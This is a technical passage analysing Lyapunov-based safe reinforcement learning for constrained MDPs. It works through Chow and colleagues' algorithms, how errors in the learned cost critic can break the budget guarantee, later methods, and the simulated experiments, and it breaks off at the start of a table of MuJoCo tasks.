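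Chow and colleagues' proof also requires that every policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state ends the episode within a fixed number of steps. A NeurIPS reviewer called this assumption very restrictive because it means that no state can recur. If an agent can return to a state once, it can return any number of times, and no fixed limit holds. The delivery robot example violates the assumption because the robot can slip repeatedly in the wet corridor. The reviewer added that the paper's own experiments seem to violate it too.

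The substitution argument shows that the expected constraint cost of the first k steps is at most L(x0) for every k. Constraint costs are never negative, so the same bound holds for the whole episode, however long it lasts. The next round also requires the new policy to finish in a finite expected time. It will if every step has an ordinary cost above some fixed positive amount and the first baseline's expected total ordinary cost is finite, because updates never raise that total.

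### Safe value iteration

Safe value iteration skips the full evaluation of ordinary cost. It keeps a table of estimated Q-values instead. In each round, the program

1. chooses the action probabilities in each state that give the lowest average Q-value within the current Lyapunov constraint,
2. updates each Q-value once, to the immediate cost plus the lowest average Q-value the constraint allows at the next state, and
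3. makes the chosen policy the new baseline, calculates its constraint cost exactly, and builds the next L from it.

The budget guarantee is unchanged, because the Q-values influence only which allowed policy the program picks, and every allowed policy is safe. But steady improvement is no longer guaranteed, since the Q-values partly reflect earlier policies and can favour an action that has stopped being a good choice. Chow and colleagues claim feasibility and convergence for this algorithm, but not that each policy is at least as good as the one before.

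### Safe but not optimal

Safe policy iteration also converges if small extra terms in both optimisation steps break ties between equally good solutions, but it may not converge to the best policy. Suppose a robot starts in room y or room z with equal probability. In each room it can take a safe exit or a hazardous one with a constraint cost of 1, and the episode ends one step later. The hazardous exit saves one minute in y and ten minutes in z, and the constraint budget is 0.25. The best policy always takes the safe exit in y and takes the hazardous exit on half of its visits to z, which saves an average of 2.5 minutes per trip.

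Starting from a policy that takes no risks, safe policy iteration with a constant auxiliary cost raises the probability of the hazardous exit by the same amount in both rooms. It stops when the probability reaches 0.25 in each room and the budget is used up, saving only 1.375 minutes per trip. At that point L equals the current policy's constraint cost in every state, so the algorithm cannot allow more risk in either room, even in exchange for less in the other, and therefore cannot move budget from y to z.

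Chow and colleagues do prove an optimality theorem, for a different auxiliary cost. For any baseline there is an ideal ε that makes L equal to the optimal policy's own constraint cost. In each state, it is the change in expected future constraint cost that would result from switching to the optimal policy's action probabilities there and following that policy afterwards. (The appendix prints this formula with the opposite sign.) In the hazard example it is 0.5 in x0 and zero elsewhere, which is the choice that reached the optimum in one update. Calculating it requires knowing the optimal policy, so Chow and colleagues replace it with an upper bound,

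ε*(x) = 2 · T_max · D_max · δ(x).

Here T_max is the maximum episode length, D_max the largest constraint cost of a single step, and δ(x) the total variation distance between the baseline and the optimal policy in state x. This distance is half the sum of the differences between their action probabilities. The theorem states that if the baseline is close enough to the optimal policy, the Lyapunov constraint built from ε* admits that policy, and dynamic programming within the constraint finds an optimum. "Close enough" includes the condition

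δ(x) ≤ (d0 − D_B(x0)) / (2 · T_max² · D_max) for every state x.

In the hazard example, the right-hand side is 0.0625 and the actual distance is 0.5. With a budget of 5, episodes of up to 200 steps and a baseline that never incurs a constraint cost, the policies could differ by at most 1 part in 16,000 in any state. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition requires a good estimate of the distance to an unknown policy, and a reviewer called the condition "not verifiable computationally".

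If the optimal policy uses the whole budget, the condition can hold only when the baseline is already optimal. In that case, the baseline's unused budget equals the difference between the two policies' constraint costs. Let δ_max be the largest distance between the policies in any state. Changing the policy in one step alters the expected remaining constraint cost by at most δ_max · T_max · D_max, and there are at most T_max steps, so the unused budget is at most δ_max · T_max² · D_max. Substituting this bound into the condition gives δ_max ≤ ½δ_max, so δ_max must be zero and the two policies must be the same.

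If the optimal policy uses less than the full budget, the budget does not limit how well an agent can do. If a policy that broke the budget had a lower ordinary cost, mixing it in at a low enough rate would reduce the optimal policy's ordinary cost and stay within the limit, so no such policy exists. The theorem therefore does not help when a CMDP is needed. Chow and colleagues suggest that repeated updates may bring the baseline close enough for the theorem to apply, but when the budget matters, this cannot happen before the baseline is optimal. The feasibility result still holds for any baseline within the budget.

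### The planning experiment

Chow and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated robot crossing a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The robot starts in one corner and must reach a randomly placed cell on the opposite side. It can move to any of the four neighbouring cells, but 5% of the time it ends up in a random neighbour instead. Each move has a cost of 1, and reaching the destination earns a reward of 1,000. Each step on an obstacle has a constraint cost of 1, and the budget is 5. Episodes last at most 200 steps. Obstacles covered between 0% and 50% of the cells, and the results are averages over 20 trials. Every method began with the policy that minimises constraint cost.

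They compared their algorithms with four alternatives, which behave very differently in the hazard example.

- The step-wise surrogate divides the budget by the maximum episode length and limits the expected constraint cost of each next step to that amount. In the example, p can never exceed 0.25.
- The super-martingale surrogate calculates a pessimistic upper bound on future constraint cost and allows only actions that keep this bound at its minimum. In the example, the agent may never take b.
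- With the Lagrangian method, intermediate policies may take b too often.
- The dual linear program has a variable for the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. With these variables, both costs are simple sums and one program solves the whole problem. It finds p = 0.5 directly.

On the grid, both surrogates stayed within the budget but hardly improved on the initial policy, whether Chow and colleagues solved them by value iteration or by policy iteration. The step-wise version may have improved so little because a budget of 5 over 200 steps leaves only 0.025 per step. The robot can therefore deliberately step onto an obstacle with a probability of at most about 2.6%, although the full budget would cover five such steps on every trip.

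Safe policy iteration stayed within the budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within the budget and was close to optimal when obstacles were sparse, but its performance fell as they became denser. Chow and colleagues attribute the fall to numerical instability. It is consistent with their theory, which does not guarantee steady improvement for this algorithm. The Lagrangian method was close to optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget at high densities, which they also attribute to numerical problems.

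The dual linear program is the strongest alternative here because it returns the exact optimum, but it takes longer to compute. Chow and colleagues measured computing times on a larger grid of 60 by 60 cells. Each round of their algorithms took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds, or about 25 minutes, and safe value iteration needed around 200, or about 83 minutes. The dual program took more than 9,500 seconds, or over two and a half hours. Their algorithms were therefore about six times faster at best, but they do not guarantee an optimal policy.

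Safety during training also has little practical value in this experiment, because a program that knows the model can plan offline. The guarantee matters when an agent has to learn from real experience, but then the transition probabilities are unavailable.

### Later methods for finite problems

In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020) proposed a different one-step condition that needs no auxiliary cost. In each state, the expected constraint cost accumulated so far plus the expected cost from there on must stay within the budget. Their feasibility theorem, unlike that of Chow and colleagues, holds only if the policy changes slowly. The limit on the change per update is the unused budget divided by 2 · T² · D_max, the same form as the optimality condition above. For 200 steps and an unused budget of 5, this is again 1 part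 in 16,000. A Lyapunov update with a constant auxiliary cost of 5/200 could raise by 0.025 the probability of an action that adds one unit of constraint cost, a change 400 times as large. Satija and colleagues also note that their final policy may be suboptimal.

Lagrangian methods have also improved. Some of the earlier proofs covered only a mixture of all the policies produced during training, so an agent had to store them and choose among them at random. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* describes newer algorithms with guarantees for the final policy. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu (2026) proves, without assuming a known model, that a related algorithm returns a near-optimal policy that stays within the budget with high probability. The number of episodes it needs grows with the fifth power of the episode length, and also grows as the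 set of policies within the budget shrinks. Liu's guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns, whereas the Lyapunov proof covers every policy produced during training, as long as the model is exact.

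## What an error in the learned cost critic does to the constraint

When the transition probabilities are unknown, or there are too many states to list, an algorithm has to estimate constraint costs from experience. Chow and colleagues propose two algorithms for this case, safe DQN and safe DPI. Safe DQN adapts safe value iteration and builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values. Safe DPI adapts safe policy iteration. Both keep the form of the Lyapunov update but replace the exact values used in the proof with network outputs.

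### Safe DQN and safe DPI

The agent stores each transition in a replay buffer, recording the state x, the action a, both costs and the next state x′. Three networks learn from batches of these records. One estimates Q-values for the ordinary cost. The cost critic, Q̂_D(x,a), estimates the constraint cost the agent will accumulate if it takes action a in state x and then follows the current policy π_B. The third network, Q̂_T(x,a), estimates how many steps remain in the episode. Training moves the cost critic towards the target

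d(x) + Σₐ′ π_B(a′|x′) · Q̂_D(x′,a′),

and moves Q̂_T towards the same expression with 1 in place of d(x). Each target contains the network's own estimate at the next state, so an error there spreads to earlier states.

The auxiliary cost is again the unused budget divided by the expected episode length, but both now come from networks:

ε = [d0 − Σₐ π_B(a|x0) · Q̂_D(x0,a)] / Σₐ π_B(a|x0) · Q̂_T(x0,a).

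The learned Lyapunov function is Q̂_L = Q̂_D + ε · Q̂_T. In each sampled state, a small linear program finds the action probabilities with the lowest ordinary cost, subject to

Σₐ [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] · Q̂_L(x,a) ≤ ε.

If the networks have no error, this method is the same as the exact one. In the hazard example, the auxiliary cost is again 0.25, and the agent may take b with probability up to 0.25.

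Chow and colleagues also give a quicker approximate solution, which adds a small bonus for randomness. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(−[Q̂(x,a) + λ·Q̂_L(x,a)]/τ), where Q̂ is the ordinary-cost network and τ sets the amount of randomness. Each state has its own penalty λ, which is zero if the constraint holds without it and otherwise takes the value at which the constraint holds with equality. The appendix prints this equality condition with a wrong sign, which would require a sum of non-negative terms to be zero. The approximation can raise the ordinary cost but does not weaken the constraint.

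The linear program gives action probabilities only for the sampled states. To cover the other states, Chow and colleagues train a policy network to imitate the program's solutions, a step called policy distillation. Training minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Safe DQN learns the ordinary cost as if the agent will switch to the linear program's choice at the next state, while safe DPI evaluates the current policy before improving it. Safe DPI can also move just part of the way from π_B to the new policy π′, using the mixture (1 − α)π_B + απ′ for some α between 0 and 1.

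The feasibility proof loses an exact quantity at each of these points:

| What the proof uses | What the learning algorithms use |
|---|---|
| A first baseline known to respect the budget | The starting policy, whether or not anyone has checked it |
| The current policy's expected constraint cost from x0 | The cost critic's output at x0 |
| The expected episode length | The output of Q̂_T at x0 |
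| Transition probabilities, and L at every possible next state | Q̂_L, fitted to recorded transitions |
| The Lyapunov constraint in every state | The constraint in a batch of sampled states |
| The linear program's solution | A policy network's imitation of it |
| A full evaluation of each new baseline | A limited number of training steps, partly on data from older policies |

The table omits errors in the ordinary-cost network because they affect only which allowed policy the agent picks. Errors in the step count can change the constraint itself. If Q̂_T estimated one remaining step instead of two in the hazard example, ε would double to 0.5. An agent that faced the same choice at both steps of an episode could then take b half the time at each, for an expected constraint cost of 1, twice the budget.

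### A hazard the baseline never visits

The baseline in the example always takes a, so the replay buffer has no record of b, and the critic's value for b is extrapolated from other data. Suppose that value is 0.4 instead of 1, and every other estimate is correct. The auxiliary cost is still 0.25, but the constraint is now 0.4p ≤ 0.25, which allows b with a probability of up to 0.625. Action b has the lower ordinary cost, so the linear program sets p to this maximum. The true expected constraint cost is then 0.625, above the budget of 0.5.

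The critic fits every recorded transition perfectly, so the training data can't reveal the mistake. The critic estimates the new policy's cost as 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25, half the budget.

Overestimating the constraint cost does not make the agent less safe. If the critic's value for b were 1.6, the agent could take b with a probability of at most 0.156, and it would only be slower than necessary. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out over many states and actions, because policy optimisation favours actions whose constraint cost looks low.

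Suppose x0 offers twenty risky actions instead of one, all with the same low ordinary cost and a true constraint cost of 1. The critic's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.6 and 0.6, so its estimate for each action is right on average. The linear program puts all the risky probability on the action with the lowest estimate, because that action appears to use the least allowance. The lowest of the twenty estimates is about 0.46 on average, which allows a probability of about 0.55, so the policy exceeds the budget even though the critic has no overall bias.

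An overestimate of an action's cost can also persist, because the agent avoids the action and so doesn't observe its true cost. The agent does take actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so it can correct those errors, but only after incurring the cost.

### When an unsafe policy becomes the baseline

Each new policy is the baseline for the next update, and the proof holds only if that baseline stays within the budget. If the critic's value for b stays at 0.4, the example continues as follows.

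| Round | Current probability of b | Critic's estimate of current cost | ε | New probability of b, and true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 1 |

After three rounds the agent always takes b. Its true constraint cost is twice the budget, and the critic still puts it at 0.4.

In practice the critic would start to learn about h after the first round. In Chow and colleagues' experiments the agent ran 50 episodes between changes of baseline, and in this example it would enter the hazard in about 31 of them. If the critic is then exactly right, the estimated unused budget is −0.125, so ε is −0.0625, and the constraint now requires the expected future cost to fall in every state. The agent has no choice of action in s or h, so no policy can satisfy the constraint there. This rules out even the current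 policy, which the exact method always allows.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* therefore adds a safeguard update that lowers the constraint cost when a policy is over budget. This update can bring the agent back within budget, but only after the estimated cost exceeds the budget, so it would never run if the critic were stuck at 0.4.

### The cost of a bounded error

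A limit on the critic's error also limits how far the constraint can be violated. The calculation is simplest with a discount factor γ, because a constant auxiliary cost ε then adds ε/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, regardless of the number of steps. In this setting, the same 2019 paper sets the auxiliary cost to (1 − γ) times the unused budget.

Let D_B(x0) be the baseline's true constraint cost from the start state and D̂(x0) the critic's estimate of it. Assume that Q̂_D is within η of the true value for every state and action, and that the new policy π satisfies the estimated constraint in every state, with ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D̂(x0)).

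1. In each state, the estimated constraint is Σₐ [π(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] · Q̂_D(x,a) ≤ ε. Replacing the estimates with true values can raise the left side by at most 2η, which is η for the new policy's actions and η for the baseline's.
2. Following π for one step and the baseline afterwards therefore costs at most ε + 2η more than following the baseline throughout. Using π for the next step as well adds at most γ(ε + 2η), and so on. The total increase is at most (ε + 2η)/(1 − γ).
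3. By the choice of ε, this total equals d0 − D̂(x0) + 2η/(1 − γ). Adding it to D_B(x0), which is at most D̂(x0) + η, gives

D_π(x0) ≤ d0 + η + 2η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a critic error of η = 0.1, the possible excess is 0.1 + 0.2/0.01 = 20.1. If each step has a constraint cost of at most 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so an error of 0.1% of that maximum allows an excess of about 20% of it. To keep the excess below 0.5, the critic would have to be accurate to about 0.0025 everywhere.

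A simple example comes close to this worst case. Suppose the baseline always takes a and never incurs a constraint cost, while taking b raises the expected cost by 0.2 in every state. The critic overestimates a by 0.1 and underestimates b by 0.1, so its estimates for the two are equal. With a budget of 0.1, the new policy may always take b, and its true cost is 0.2/0.01 = 20. This requires the errors to point the same way at every step. If they varied from state to state independently of the policy, most of them would cancel.

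The bound is relative to d0 rather than to the previous policy's cost, so errors do not accumulate without limit over many rounds. This holds as long as the critic's error stays within η for each new baseline and the constraint still has a solution in every state.

The bound also omits the error from distilling the linear program's solution into the policy network. If the network's action probabilities differ from that solution by a total variation distance of 0.001 in every state, then by the same argument distillation can add up to another 9.9 to the constraint cost when γ = 0.99 and each step costs at most 1.

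### Why the error of a deep network is unknown

The bound requires a value of η that holds for every state and action, but training measures the average squared gap between the critic's output and its target on recorded transitions. That average can be small even when errors in rare states are large, and it doesn't measure the error for actions the agent has never tried.

Even if the critic matched its expected target to within ρ for every state and action, its error η could be as large as ρ/(1 − γ). This bound holds because the Bellman operator is a contraction, so η is at most ρ + γη. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.001 is compatible with an error of 0.1, which allows the excess of 20.1.

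A new policy also reaches states that were rare or absent in the old policy's data, and the critic's accuracy matters most in those states. Kushwaha and Biron list this distribution shift among the open problems for Lyapunov methods. Chow and colleagues expect safe DPI to stay safe and keep improving under the explicit assumption that its networks have low errors, but they give no way to check that assumption.

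### The 2018 learning experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the learning algorithms on the obstacle grid from their planning experiment, without giving the agent the transition probabilities. In the standard setting, obstacles covered 30% of the cells. They tested budgets of 1 and 5 obstacle steps per episode, and for each budget the agent received either a colour image of the whole map or its position as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the occupied cell and 0s elsewhere. In each iteration, the agent ran one 100-step episode and the networks took ten training steps on batches of 128 records.

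The comparison included DQN and DPI without constraints, and a Lagrangian method whose fixed multiplier came from an extensive grid search. Averaged over 20 trials, safe DQN and safe DPI learned to solve all four versions of the task within the budget, in some cases with returns similar to the unconstrained algorithms' returns. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and was more likely to exceed the budget during training. With a budget of 5 and one-hot input, it did not stay safe throughout. A version that learned its multiplier did about as badly or worse.

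However, every run began from a randomised policy, which Chow and colleagues chose to make the tasks harder. The algorithms' pseudocode requires a feasible initial policy, so the first premise of the safety proof was not guaranteed to hold. They report that once an algorithm found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. This is encouraging about the later part of training, but it does not cover the search for the first safe policy.

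The random start also made the cost easier for the critic to learn. A random policy tries every action and runs into obstacles, so the critic's early training data included their cost. The experiments therefore did not test the case in the hazard example, where a cautious baseline leaves the critic with no data about the danger.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) ran safe DQN on similar grids with budgets of 1 and 5, and it reached a safe policy only at the end of training. The same happened on a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles and a budget of 10 collisions, where the agent could see only a 5 by 8 window of cells. They also note that in many real tasks nobody knows a feasible baseline in advance.

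### Safety margins and smaller steps

If η is known, a designer can restore the guarantee by planning with a smaller budget, d0 − η − 2η/(1 − γ). With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the original budget d0 must exceed 20.1. With the same γ, a budget of 5 would need η below 0.025.

When η is unknown, the designer can only guess how large a margin to use. Suppose the designer of the hazard example plans with a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the critic's value for b is 0.4. The first update allows b with a probability of 0.375, which is safe, but the second raises it to 0.5625, which is unsafe. The margin delays the violation by one update, which helps only if the critic learns the true cost in that time.

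Smaller updates reduce the bound. The 2η in the derivation covers the worst case, in which the new policy shares no actions with the baseline. If safe DPI moves only a fraction α of the way to the new policy, this term shrinks to 2αη, and the excess is at most η + 2αη/(1 − γ), provided that the estimated unused budget is not negative. With α = 0.01, the bound falls from 20.1 to 0.3.

A small step also gives the critic time to learn. With α = 0.1, the first update in the hazard example raises the probability of b to 0.0625 instead of 0.625. The agent then enters the hazard about three times in 50 episodes, which is well within the budget and gives the critic its first data on the hazard. However, the policy improves more slowly, and the bound still contains an unknown η.

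### Ensembles and uncertainty estimates

Networks trained on different samples of the data tend to give similar estimates where data are plentiful and different ones where they extrapolate. Suppose five critics estimate b's value as 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Using the highest estimate would limit the probability of b to 0.19, which is safe. This fails if all five underestimate b, which can happen because networks of the same design can make the same extrapolation errors.

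Jeddi and colleagues use an ensemble to predict the probability that a sequence of actions will violate the constraint within a set number of steps. Each network trains on its own resampling of the data. They also use dropout, which switches off random units in a network, so that repeated predictions from the same network vary. The agent then chooses the actions that minimise

λₑ · (mean predicted probability) + λᵥ · (standard deviation of the predictions).

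A positive λᵥ steers the agent away from uncertain actions. Jeddi and colleagues report a value of −2,000, which makes uncertain actions more attractive because the agent chooses actions by minimising a quantity that includes the λᵥ term. They wanted to avoid discouraging exploration and relied on safe DQN to guarantee safety. But in their algorithm the agent follows this rule during training, while safe DQN trains alongside. The Lyapunov constraint therefore doesn't restrict the agent's actions during training, even if the cost critic is perfect.

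In experiments by Jeddi and colleagues, the full method met the constraints from the early episodes, while safe DQN met them only at the end. The full method also used a transformer to give the agent a memory of earlier observations, and the researchers credit much of the improvement in return to this memory. So the comparison with safe DQN does not show how much of the gain in safety came from the uncertainty estimates. The spread of an ensemble can indicate likely extrapolation, but it is not a proven bound on the critic's error.

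### Backward value functions

Satija and colleagues remove two of the substitutions, because their one-step condition requires neither an auxiliary cost nor an estimate of the episode length. One part of that condition is the constraint cost so far, which they estimate with a backward value function. This function is trained on the same transitions as an ordinary critic, but its target adds the present cost to the estimate at the previous state instead of the next one. The estimate depends less on extrapolation because it covers states the current policy has already visited.

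An ordinary critic must estimate the other part, the cost still to come. The hazard example shows that its errors can do more damage here than under the Lyapunov constraint. No cost has accumulated in x0, so with exact values the condition is p ≤ 0.5, which allows the best policy immediately. If the critic estimates the cost of b at 0.4, the condition becomes 0.4p ≤ 0.5, and the agent may always take b. With the same error, the Lyapunov constraint limited p to 0.625 at the first step because it released only half of the budget at that step.

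Satija and colleagues' feasibility theorem would prevent the jump by limiting the policy change to 0.0625 per update, but the actor-critic algorithm printed in their paper has no step that enforces this limit. The theory also assumes that the system has settled into a steady pattern of visits to states, and they acknowledge a gap between this assumption and their implementation.

On a 12 by 12 grid where each pit cost 10 and the budget was 20, the method respected the budget better than the Lyapunov approach over 20 runs but earned somewhat less reward. It also respected the limit better in simulated locomotion tasks, except in one where a point-shaped agent had to circle within a narrow region. In that task, some runs trained with the policy-gradient method PPO ended in a good policy within the limit. In others the agent entered an infeasible set of states and never recovered, even though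 the algorithm included a recovery update that reduces only the constraint cost.

All these experiments started from a random policy, and the method exceeded its constraint budget very early in training on the grid and circling tasks.

### Measuring the constraint cost directly

An agent can estimate the baseline's own cost without a critic by running the baseline policy for n independent episodes and averaging their costs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from the true expected cost. In the hazard example, each episode costs 0 or 1. After 50 episodes, the true expected cost is at most 0.17 above the average with 95% confidence, so a policy passes the test for a budget of 0.5 if its average is 0.33 or less.

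This test justifies the premise that the current baseline is safe, with a stated probability and no assumptions about the networks. It can take a lot of data. If episode costs can range from 0 to 100, a margin of 0.5 requires about 60,000 episodes, although sharper inequalities need fewer when costs vary little. The test applies only to a policy that has already run. Whether the next policy is safe still depends on the critic's estimates for actions the baseline rarely or never takes. Liu's finite-sample guarantee does not remove this dependence, because it covers only the final policy.

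## Enforcing the constraint with continuous actions

Safe DQN and safe DPI give each action its own variable in a linear program, so they need a short list of actions. A motor command is a real number, and a robot with eight joints needs eight of them at every step. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, extended the Lyapunov method to such commands. They posted a first version in 2019 as *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* and presented a revised one at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2020.

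The policy is now a neural network with weights θ, and its output is a probability density over actions. The Lyapunov constraint becomes

∫ [π_θ(a|x) − π_B(a|x)] · Q_L(x,a) da ≤ ε for every state x.

The integral usually has no closed form when Q_L is a neural network. The inequality must also hold at every state, and a continuous state space has infinitely many states. All states now share the weights θ, so a change meant for one state also alters the policy in others.

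Chow and colleagues propose two ways around this. Parameter projection, or θ-projection, restricts how the weights may change. Action projection, or a-projection, corrects each action before the agent carries it out. Both work with standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust θ to lower the ordinary cost. The experiments use PPO, which learns from the current policy's own data, and DDPG, which can also reuse older data from a replay buffer.

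### Parameter projection

The first step is to linearize the constraint in the weights. For a small change from the baseline weights θ_B, the left side of the constraint is approximately b(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_B), where b(x) is the gradient of the expected Q_L in state x with respect to θ. The agent can estimate this gradient from sampled actions, without computing the integral over actions.

That still leaves infinitely many constraints. It would be enough to enforce the one for the worst state, but a maximum over states is not differentiable, and Chow and colleagues warn that it can make training numerically unstable. They replace "for every state" with an average over sampled states:

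b̄ᵀ(θ − θ_B) ≤ ε,

where b̄ is the average of b(x). The update minimises a linear estimate of the ordinary cost, with gradient c, plus a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the baseline. The penalty is (β/2)(θ − θ_B)ᵀH(θ − θ_B), where H is the second derivative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With only one linear constraint, the solution has a formula:

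θ − θ_B = −(1/β) · H⁻¹(c + λb̄), with λ = max{0, −(βε + b̄ᵀH⁻¹c) / (b̄ᵀH⁻¹b̄)}.

Like a Lagrangian multiplier, λ sets a price on constraint cost. But the algorithm calculates it afresh at every update, so it does not lag behind the policy as a learned multiplier does. (The printed pseudo-code computes b̄ from the ordinary-cost critic, apparently by mistake.)

### The link to constrained policy optimization

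With a constant auxiliary cost, Q_L differs from the cost critic Q_D only by a constant, which has no effect on the gradient. Substituting ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D_B(x0)) and dividing by 1 − γ gives

D_B(x0) + b̄ᵀ(θ − θ_B)/(1 − γ) ≤ d0.

Chow and colleagues point out that this is the constraint used in constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017. Unlike parameter projection, CPO also runs a backtracking line search, which shrinks a proposed step until it passes a test on sampled data.

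The equivalence places CPO within the Lyapunov family, but the Lyapunov function no longer appears in the formula. The left side is a linear estimate of the new policy's total constraint cost, so the formula approximates the original budget constraint and no longer limits the change in any individual state.

To see what this loses, let Δ(x) be the amount by which one step of the new policy, followed by the baseline, raises the expected constraint cost from x. The exact cost of the new policy is

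D_π(x0) = D_B(x0) + (average of Δ over the states the new policy visits)/(1 − γ),

where the average gives earlier visits more weight because of the discount. If Δ(x) ≤ ε in every state, it doesn't matter which states the new policy visits. The averaged constraint uses the states that the baseline visits, and the new policy may visit others.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, so the unused budget is 5. The new policy lowers the expected constraint cost by 0.1 in nine tenths of the baseline's visits and raises it by 1 in the remaining tenth. The average change is 0.01, so the policy passes the test. But if the new policy makes a fifth of its own visits to the states where the cost rises, the average becomes 0.12 and the total constraint cost rises by 12, more than twice the unused budget. A check in every state would have rejected this policy, because 1 is greater than 0.05.

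Averaging has the advantage of allowing more risk in one state in exchange for less in another, which safe policy iteration could not do in the earlier two-room example.

### Action projection

Action projection brings back a constraint for each state the agent meets. It uses a safety layer, a final stage of the policy network that corrects unsafe actions, which Gal Dalal and colleagues had developed in 2018 for constraints on single steps. The network proposes an action u = π_θ(x), and the layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the Lyapunov constraint:

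minimise ½‖a − u‖² subject to Q_L(x,a) − Q_L(x,a_B) ≤ ε,

where a_B is the baseline's action. Because Q_L is a neural network, this problem has no general formula. Chow and colleagues replace the left side of the constraint with its linear approximation around a_B, which gives gᵀ(a − a_B) ≤ ε, where g is the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action at a_B. The allowed actions now form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary.

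If u already satisfies the linear constraint, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the nearest allowed action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there is straight against g. So a = u − λg for some λ > 0. Putting this into gᵀ(a − a_B) = ε and solving for λ covers both cases:

a = u − λg, with λ = max{0, [gᵀ(u − a_B) − ε] / gᵀg}.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* prints the first formula with a plus sign, which would push an unsafe action further from the boundary. The 2020 version has the correct minus sign.

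For a numerical case, let the action be a robot's forward speed and turning rate, both measured from the baseline's action, so a_B = (0, 0). Take g = (0.3, 0.4), ε = 0.1 and a proposal u = (1, 0.5). The linear estimate of the increase in constraint cost is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is too high. Then λ = (0.5 − 0.1)/0.25 = 1.6, and the corrected action is

(1, 0.5) − 1.6 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.52, −0.14).

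Its estimated increase is 0.156 − 0.056 = 0.1, which equals the allowance. With the plus sign, the action would be (1.48, 1.14) and the estimated increase would be 0.9, which is worse than the original proposal.

The formula ignores limits on the motors. If the turning rate could not go below the baseline's value, the robot would carry out (0.52, 0) instead, with an estimated increase of 0.156. A numerical solver can include such limits. As before, the baseline's action is always allowed if the baseline is within budget, but there may be no allowed action if the baseline is over budget.

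The 2020 version also adds a mixing weight η between 0 and 1. The layer moves the proposal to (1 − η)u + ηa_B and then projects the result. In the example, η = 0.5 gives (0.32, 0.01), which is on the same boundary but closer to the baseline.

### When the critic is curved

The projected action satisfies the linearized constraint but may violate the true one, which can be curved. Suppose the exact increase in constraint cost is gᵀa + ½‖a‖². For the action (0.52, −0.14), the linear term is 0.1 and the quadratic term adds 0.145, so the true increase is 0.245. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.99, the total constraint cost would rise by 24.5, exceeding the unused budget of 10. The whole excess comes from linearization, because this calculation assumes a perfect critic.

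With η = 0.5, the true increase falls to about 0.15, which is still too high. Chow and colleagues argue that the pull towards the baseline keeps the action close enough for the curved part to be negligible "for most practical purposes". But the pull sets no maximum distance, and they give no bound on the curvature. A more direct remedy would be a line search that moves the action back towards the baseline until the critic's own constraint holds. In this example, it would stop at about 55% of the distance.

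Linearization can fail completely when the baseline already takes the action with the lowest constraint cost. If that action is not at the edge of the permitted range, the gradient g is zero and the linear constraint becomes 0 ≤ ε, which every action satisfies. With the same curvature, the proposal (1, 0.5) would pass unchanged and raise the constraint cost by 0.625, over six times the allowance. The policy with the lowest constraint cost, a natural first baseline, takes such actions in every state.

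Action projection also depends on the critic's slope, which can be wrong even when the critic's values are nearly right. An error of 0.01·sin(50a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 0.5, as large as the gradient in the numerical example. The critic-error bound derived earlier limits only errors in value, so it does not cover errors in slope.

Linearization introduces no error if the constraint is already linear in the action. *CALOS* (2026) describes a safety layer for quadrotors that uses a stability Lyapunov function. Torque enters the equations of motion linearly, so the decrease condition is a linear inequality in the torque. In tests, the quadrotor never exceeded its tilt limits on the training trajectory, and exceeded them for at most three steps in a row after large disturbances. This approach needs a model of how torque affects the motion, while Chow and colleagues' method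 does not.

### Correcting a policy after it goes over budget

For policies that break the budget despite the projection, Chow and colleagues write the safeguard update as

θ ← θ − α_sg · ∇D(x0),

where ∇D(x0) is the gradient of the policy's constraint cost with respect to θ, and α_sg is a separate learning rate. The update ignores the ordinary cost. A large α_sg brings the policy back quickly but can make it overly cautious. They also suggest planning with a reduced budget, d0(1 − δ), where δ is a safety margin.

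Because the safeguard starts only after a violation, some policies will still be unsafe. Suppose the budget is 25, the current constraint cost is 24, and each ordinary update raises the cost by 3, so the next policy has a cost of 27. If a safeguard update lowers the cost by 3, training alternates between 24 and 27, and half of the policies are unsafe even though the average cost is only 0.5 over budget. If it lowers the cost by 9, training repeats the sequence 27, 18, 21, 24, and a quarter of the policies are unsafe. A stronger correction makes violations less frequent but cannot prevent the violation that triggers it.

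The paper's 2019 abstract describes an agent that acts only through safe policies, and the 2020 abstract changes this to "near-safe policies". The 2020 version also states that the algorithms do not explicitly account for approximation error and so have "no provable safety guarantee".

### The simulated locomotion tasks

Chow and colleagues tested both projections on four tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each constraint cost is a simple count.

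| Task | Goal | What counts towards the budget | Longest episode | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
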